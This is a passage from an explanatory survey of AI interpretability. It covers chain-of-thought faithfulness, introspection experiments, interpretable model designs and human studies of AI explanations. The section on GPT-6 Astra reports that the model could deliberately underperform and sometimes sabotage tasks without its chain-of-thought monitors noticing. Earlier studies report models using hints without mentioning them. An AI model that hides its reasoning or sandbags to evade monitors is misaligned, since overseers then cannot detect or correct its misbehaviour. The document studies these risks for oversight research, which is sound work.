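To use the hints in these experiments, the model only has to copy a letter, which it can do without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that developers who monitor models may not need complete faithfulness. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning. If a model can't do a harmful task without the scratchpad, someone reading it has a good chance of noticing the attempt.

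Emmons and colleagues tested this idea on Google's Gemini models by making the hints harder to use. In 2026, Arav Dhoot repeated the test on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One hint was an instruction to number the letters from A = 0 and calculate (X + D) modulo 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hinted answer is C.

When given a simple hint, every model picked the hinted option and left the hint unmentioned more often than it picked that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. Outsiders see only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, however, and the summary may omit some mentions of the hint. When the hint required calculation, the largest difference was 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the calculation.

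This is good evidence that difficult reasoning tends to appear in the text of current models. But the models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or because they were less inclined to use them, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Difficulty also depends on the model. Most needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Models often showed calculations they could have done without writing them out. Dhoot warns that this could change if developers trained them against monitors.

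Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested more directly whether the written steps affect the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, the final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The errors were numerical in the mathematics questions and verbal in the others, so the researchers also tried numerical errors in hard arithmetic problems, where 64.5% of the answers became wrong.

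On hard tasks, changing a model's written reasoning often changes its answer. If the model still answers correctly after researchers plant an error in that reasoning, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the error or corrected it. Even if the answer depends on the written reasoning, the text may leave out much of how the model reached the answer.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced models' written reasoning with meaningless filler text. The filler contains no reasoning steps, but each extra token gives the model another set of activations to calculate with. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on an arithmetic task rose from 45.8% to 57.0%. Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, but differences in which answers the researchers could count may have inflated that gain. GPT-5.2 gained little on arithmetic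 and did slightly worse on multiplication. A model may therefore need the extra tokens for a calculation that its words do not describe.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The card reports a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

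OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that its concerns about evasion rest largely on tests with such instructions, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid encoded reasoning in ordinary-looking text. But it also reports in the system card that Astra was harder to monitor in standard tests, which did not encourage evasion. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought.

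The design of future models could make this problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more calculation before producing each word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

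### Can a model report its own activations?

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, its attention layers can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, so an accurate explanation is possible in principle. The explanation is hard to check because researchers seldom know what the correct one would be.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this by putting a known concept into a model's activations. To find the direction for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations when someone asked the model about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the direction to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model succeeded only if it reported an injection before naming the concept, because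 otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions that it normally answered no. The injections did not increase its yes answers. The model noticed random directions in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were injected at a much greater strength. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the injection.

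In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. If he had injected the direction for "bread" into the activations before the forced answer, the model was more likely to call the word intentional. Its claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations. In his published examples, when the model called the word intentional, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

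Later studies also distinguish noticing an injection from identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the first experiment on large open-weight models. The models detected something unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) again found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model responded in the assistant role produced by its later training, which suggests that this training brings out much of the ability. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts, and the model correctly named "volcano", which was not among its training examples.

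These experiments show that some of a model's reports depend on its internal states, but not that it can explain its decisions. Naming one strong, artificial signal is much easier than working out which of many ordinary activations led to an answer. A model's denial that a state is present is also weak evidence, since even Opus 4.1 missed about four injections in five.

### Using a stated reason

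Some stated reasons are useful whether or not they are faithful. If a model writes out a proof, a mathematician can check each line without knowing how the model found it. The check shows whether the proof establishes its conclusion, which may be all the mathematician needs.

If a chain of thought mentions a leaked answer key, an investigator can follow up on whether the key influenced the model. The lack of a mention is less useful and hardly shows that the key had no influence, because Young's main judge found no acknowledgement of the hint in about three in ten of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer.

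The reason a model gives after answering is best treated as a guess about the model, and the user can often test that guess. Suppose a chatbot recommends one laptop over another because its battery lasts longer. The user can swap the two battery figures and ask again in a new conversation, preferably several times because answers vary. If the recommendation stays the same, battery life did not decide it. If the recommendation usually changes, battery life affects the choice, though the order of the laptops might too.

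*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments of this kind to evaluate models' explanations without planting hints. It found that some chains of thought gave the wrong cause for a choice. Others gave a cause that was not wrong, but nobody could have read them and predicted what the model would do.

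## Models built to be interpretable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should stop building opaque models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives and then trying to explain them. She argues that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable for such decisions, and that an inherently interpretable model can usually perform as well.

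### The case against explaining afterwards

Rudin mainly criticizes surrogate models. A surrogate that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so one that people use alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the reader usually can't tell which cases those are.

A surrogate can also reproduce a model's outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear. If its scores do not change linearly with age, a linear surrogate may use race to make up for the curve it cannot fit. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not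 depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Rudin's objection that "explanations must be wrong" is right about surrogates but not about some other post-hoc explanations, such as sufficient reasons. The journal paper's length and font size, for example, did guarantee its rejection.

She also gives practical reasons to prefer simple models. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who could read the model would know to consider the charge separately. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries about each person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. That is a good argument for using fewer inputs, though an opaque model could have few inputs too.

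### An additive model that doctors could correct

The pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of death shows what people can do with a readable model. Caruana and colleagues (2015) used an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

score = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(blood pressure) + *f*₃(asthma) + …

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the total score into a probability. Unlike a linear model, an additive model can use a curve for each input, so risk might stay level until age 50 and then climb. Doctors can look at a graph of each curve. Plain additive models cannot represent inputs whose effects depend on each other, such as the height and width of a box, but researchers can add terms for particular pairs.

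Suppose the constant is −2, a patient's age adds 0.8, blood pressure adds 0.3 and asthma subtracts 0.7. The total is −1.6, which gives a 17% risk of death. If the doctors set the asthma term to zero, the total becomes −0.9 and the risk rises to 29%. They know exactly how the edit will change every patient's score, because the score is just the sum of the constant and the terms shown on the graphs.

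In the real model, doctors could see the asthma term and recognise that it reflected the extra care asthmatic patients had received, so the developers could edit that one term. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because the new model might learn the same pattern from related entries, such as an inhaler prescription.

The model did not supply the right value for the term. The records covered patients who had received the extra care, so they could not show how many would have died without it. The doctors noticed the error because it contradicted what they knew about asthma, and they might have accepted an equally misleading curve for an obscure blood test.

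### Many equally accurate models

Rudin suggests that accurate, readable models might be common because limited data can't single out one best model. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 test cases right, chance typically moves that figure by about 1.3 percentage points, so many different models may be effectively tied for best. Researchers call the models within a chosen margin of the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains models that simpler ones can approximate well, and some of those simpler models should be accurate enough to belong to the set too.

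D'Amour and colleagues treated this situation, underspecification, as a danger, but Rudin also sees it as an opportunity because developers can choose the model that experts can check.

Her argument is a conjecture, and a large number of models is not enough to make it true. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that performed almost equally well, but nobody could interpret any of them.

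The evidence is better for tables of data with meaningful columns. An algorithm called CORELS produced this complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
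4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises the share of wrong predictions in the training data plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, each extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list it found had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS.

That comparison is weak evidence about deep learning, because COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Two of her other examples are more relevant. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models were just as accurate, and her team won a prize with an additive model. In a project to predict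 failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions.

Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and all of it uses data in which people had already chosen columns with clear meanings. Photographs and text have no such columns. A short rule about the brightness of a single pixel would be easy to follow but would not recognise a bird. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images, and that interpretability is harder to define for them.

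Cynthia Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even the weaker rule would show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using an interpretable model in each application.

### Prototypes and named concepts

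Rudin's example for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training images, called prototypes. To identify a sparrow, an ordinary network turns each region of the photograph into a list of numbers. Another layer then measures how closely any region matches each prototype, such as a typical head or throat. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

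The similarities determine the answer, but an opaque network calculates them. A birdwatcher who sees that the network matched one bird's head to another can't tell whether it responded to the beak, the colour or the leaves in the background.

Several prototypes may also match the same part of the bird. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to ordinary training, which pushes each class's features towards a single average. They force each class's prototypes to point in perpendicular directions and penalise overlapping regions. They report higher accuracy and more faithful explanations, but the birdwatcher would still need to work out what each match meant.

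In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network estimates how strongly each of a set of named properties, or concepts, is present, and another part predicts the answer from those estimates alone. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace this design to Koh and colleagues in 2020. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A doctor who disagreed with an estimate could correct it and see how the answer changed.

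The weakness of this design is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose a model for screening job applications gives "sports" a value of 0.9 for men who play football and 0.7 for women who do. Both values indicate that the applicant plays a sport, but if the weight on sports is 2, the concept adds 1.8 points to the men's scores and 1.4 to the women's. The weight shows exactly how the concept affects the score, but a reader relying on the concept's name wouldn't know that the score also depends on gender.

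Koh and colleagues reduced leakage by training the concept estimator separately and training the final part on the true concept labels, so the final part can't learn to use hidden differences between estimates. But the model loses any useful information that the concepts leave out, which is a serious problem for a language model that has to write about any subject.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

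Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs adapted the bottleneck to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They built an automated system that extracted descriptive tags from 44 million passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these concepts to label a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in several hidden tokens at a time instead of always predicting the next one.

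Most of the model is a transformer. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the transformer's final activations into three parts:

activations = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each known concept has a name, a direction and a strength between 0 and 1. There are many more unknown concepts, which work the same way but have no names. The residual is whatever remains. Because the output layer calculates weighted sums, the score for each possible token divides exactly into the same three parts.

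Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 5, with 2 from known concepts, 2.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The measure that Madsen and colleagues call concept contribution would be 90%, because it counts both known and unknown concepts, but only 40% of the score comes from concepts that have a name.

The exactness of the split is also less impressive than it sounds, because the residual makes up any difference between the concepts and the original activations. The three parts would add up for any language model and any list of directions, including random ones.

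Steerling-8B is distinctive in its training. One part of the loss rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts, another trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones don't capture, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups. Training also randomly removes some of the residual so that the model learns not to rely on it, and sometimes replaces the model's concept estimates with the true labels to reduce leakage.

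Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effect of a change to the model or its input, and if training has prepared the model for that kind of change. If "football" contributes 1.5 to the score for "goal", removing it should lower the score by 1.5. The additive design guarantees this as long as the other parts stay fixed. If the computer recalculated the residual after the removal, the residual would add the 1.5 back.

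This guarantee doesn't show that "football" is the right name. To check the names, the researchers asked another language model whether the tokens each concept favours match its label. They also had people rate how well labels fitted groups of characteristic words. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, human-written labels 3.50 and the closest set of wrong labels 2.72. These results suggest the labels make sense to people, but a well-named concept could still leak information about something else.

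Steerling-8B's training also helps with measuring the effect of removing a word, because a hidden word is a normal input for the model, unlike the grey patches that confuse image classifiers. However, its word scores come from Integrated Gradients, which averages over inputs partway between a hidden word and a visible one. Training includes only the two endpoints, so hiding the word and running the model again would be a more direct test.

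Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In smaller experiments, adding the concept module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. These are the developers' own results, but they are good evidence that a language model can have named concepts without losing much ability.

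The named concepts contribute directly to the output but don't determine it alone. They are also computed only after the transformer has run, so a strongly active "football" concept doesn't show a reader how the model recognised the topic. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, reserve the term "interpretable model" for one whose decision logic is explicit and simple enough for people to follow. Steerling-8B does not meet that standard, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

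### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make a transformer's internal computation easier to follow. At each step of training, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still worked when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance.

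The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer later finds the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10.

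The researchers therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it fail by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long nested lists caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability too. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict failures and then confirmed them in the complete model.

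These circuits consist of the model's own weights, so studying them doesn't require a stand-in that may behave differently from the original. On the tasks tested, they largely determine the answer. But Gao and colleagues fully examined only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day. Some components also have many connections outside the circuit, so their role in one task may not describe everything they do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

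Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

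They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators that convert activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. People would still use the ordinary model, so explanations drawn from the sparse one need testing like any other post-hoc explanation.

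### When a readable model is too large

A person may understand every part of a model but not the whole. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour, even under optimistic assumptions. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, the whole would be too long to understand even if the parts were easier to read.

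For tabular data, Rudin proposes limiting the model's size during training, as CORELS does with λ. She also points out that a large model can give each person a short explanation. If a lender had a separate rule for each of 5,000 postcodes, an applicant would need to read only one. An auditor looking for discrimination would have to compare all 5,000, so a model that the applicant can read easily may be too large for the auditor.

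Even a short model can mislead someone who reads it correctly. *No silver bullet* argues that the explanations people find by inspecting decision trees and rule lists may include many unnecessary conditions. For example, someone going down the CORELS list for a 30-year-old woman with five prior offences would check her age and sex before reaching the third rule, and might tell her that they were part of the reason for the prediction. But anyone with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction, whatever their age or sex.

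The article therefore recommends computing explanations for readable models too. For decision trees and rule lists, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary conditions. For the woman in the CORELS example, that reason is "more than three prior offences", which she can check against the list's four rules.

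## Whether explanations improve human decisions

Even an accurate explanation may not change what people do with a model's advice. To test whether it does, researchers randomly choose who receives an explanation, as in a drug trial, and compare the decisions people make with and without one.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance on an AI system means accepting its advice when the advice is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

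Average accuracy can hide a change in how people rely on a model. Suppose a model labels 50 reviews as positive or negative and gets 42 right and 8 wrong. Without explanations, people accept 95% of the correct labels and reject 60% of the wrong ones, so they get about 44.7 reviews right (39.9 + 4.8). With explanations, they accept 97% of the correct labels but reject only 50% of the wrong ones, and again get about 44.7 right (40.7 + 4.0). Their accuracy is the same, but they catch fewer of the model's mistakes, which is a serious loss if they are there to catch mistakes.

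A study that shows people only correct advice cannot detect this loss. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice, a limitation its authors acknowledge, so participants who accepted every piece of advice would have been right every time.

Measuring users' trust does not show whether explanations improve their decisions either. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence in a system, from reliance, practical dependence on it. They note that the American defence research agency DARPA made users' trust the central aim of its explainable AI programme. But if an explanation increases people's trust in right and wrong advice equally, they will accept more of both.

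### A readable model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better decisions with inherently interpretable models, which let them see exactly how the model works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The first three experiments also varied whether the model used two features or eight. All versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

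People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without a formula. In the first two experiments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's predictions.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula made no difference. In the fourth, people who saw the formula again corrected the price less, unless a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination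 of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, although the experiments did not measure attention directly. The participants were laypeople, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently.

The formula did help the researchers themselves, who read its coefficients to find an apartment that the model would misprice. A readable model can therefore help someone looking for its faults, even if it doesn't help someone using it to make one decision after another.

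### Highlights that increased agreement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that in earlier studies reporting that explanations improve decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that persuades people to agree with it more often will improve their results, whether or not it helps them recognise its mistakes.

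Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, meaning its estimated probability of being right. Others also saw an explanation, which for reviews was highlights chosen by LIME or one of the researchers, and for logic questions was a short written argument. On the reviews, the AI was 84% accurate and people earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, so they had a reason not to copy the AI.

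On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted words that supported the answer. In all three tasks, no type of explanation was significantly better than showing only the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

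When the AI was wrong about the book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw it make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They may have become more suspicious without getting better at finding the right answer.

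### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

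Clinicians became 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw predictions and image-based explanations from a model that had not been deliberately biased. Biased models made clinicians much less accurate, and explanations did not help them regain that accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

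A more faithful explanation might not have solved this problem, because the fault was already visible. The clinicians still had to notice it, realise that it made the prediction unreliable, and work out the diagnosis themselves.

Heat maps may also add little to a good prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked under these conditions in sequence, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

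### Radiologists and a language model

Language models can give reasons in words, which a doctor may find easier to assess than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases to diagnose. They randomly assigned each radiologist to receive no advice or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, now an old model.

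| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | How often radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis that had a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% for the first |
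| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. However, GPT-4 was right on one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, which alone would make a radiologist who always accepted its diagnosis 5 points more accurate.

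Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better. Among cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, but this comparison excluded cases where the advice might have made the most difference.

They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column of the table does not support this, because radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with little or no explanation. These percentages come from only a few cases, and GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format. The trial is good evidence that asking a language model for step-by-step reasoning can improve diagnoses, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning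 helps doctors catch the model's mistakes.

### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

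When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

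Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. But this finding comes from comparing different experiments, so it does not rule out an effect in particular circumstances.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found one circumstance in which explanations may help. Some experiments gave participants the right answer after each case as feedback. When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI tended to do better together than either did alone (*g* = 0.30). When they had explanations without feedback, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.31). Perhaps feedback helps people learn what the explanations look like when the AI is wrong.

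The evidence for this is still tentative. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations also involved feedback, and their average is too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback. When people and an AI do better together than either does alone, the explanations may not be the reason. Bansal's participants received feedback after every answer and outperformed both the AI and unaided people, even when they saw only the AI's confidence.

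Feedback is also hard to provide for many real decisions. For example, a lender rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Berger and colleagues note that people learn less when feedback is late or unreliable.

### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

People may see an adviser as competent simply because the adviser gives an explanation. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are more likely to agree with someone who offers an explanation, even when it is wrong. In the radiology trial, Spitzer and colleagues found that the correctness of GPT-4's explanation had only a limited effect on whether radiologists accepted its diagnosis.

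Checking an explanation also takes effort. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Among those who had seen explanations, 138 said they used them, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while another 29 used them to read faster. Skimming a review for highlighted praise saves time, but the reader may miss the complaint at the end. Hardly anyone used the explanations to check the AI on the logic questions, perhaps because following an argument takes more work than looking at a highlighted phrase.

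An explanation may give even a careful reader no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in a similar style and length. Highlights in a review have the same weakness, because a mostly negative beer review may still praise the colour and the smell, and an AI that wrongly labels it positive can highlight that praise. Even if the highlights are perfectly faithful to the model, they don't show whether it gave the complaints enough weight.

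### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Some explanations, like the written proof mentioned earlier, let a person check an answer directly. Suppose a model classifies 8,633 as not prime. Checking this from scratch could take many divisions, but if the output includes the factorization 89 × 97 = 8,633, a person can confirm the answer with one multiplication. A wrong answer could not come with a valid explanation of this kind, because a prime number has no such factors.

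Few everyday questions can be checked so decisively, but some come close. When a model answers a question about a contract, it can quote the relevant clause. The reader can look the clause up, but would still have to check that no other clause overrides it.

Two cases described earlier fit this idea. The warning about the three-bathroom apartment did not explain the model, but it pointed to a fact people could confirm at a glance. The doctors who reviewed the pneumonia model could compare its curve for asthma with what they knew about the disease. But neither case tests the idea directly, because nobody varied how hard the explanation was to check while keeping everything else the same.

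### Developers and the evidence they use

Developers are better placed than clinicians to benefit from explanations because, if they recognise a suspected fault, they can test it before acting on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people about what they had wanted from an explanation method in a recent project and whether it had helped. Debugging was a goal for 18. The method was at least moderately helpful for 26 (76.5%), including 15 who said it helped significantly. But 15 (44.1%) said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and only four had run a user study.

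These answers do not necessarily conflict. An explanation that helps a developer find a real bug is useful even if the developer could not have judged its quality beforehand. But 20 respondents also wanted to increase trust, and greater trust does not show that an explanation was right. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked these methods may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also cite earlier research by Kaur and colleagues in which some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused.

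Researchers who develop explanation methods seldom test them on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and 56% as evaluating faithfulness, but only 11% as including a user study. These figures are approximate, especially the 11%, because the researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and disagreed with 12% of them. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

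User studies are slow and expensive, so Moshkovitz and colleagues propose using them to find out which automatic measures to trust. For example, researchers could test whether people catch more of a model's errors when its explanations score higher for faithfulness. If they do, developers could use that score to compare new methods for the same task without running a user study each time.

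## When it is reasonable to rely on a model that nobody can explain

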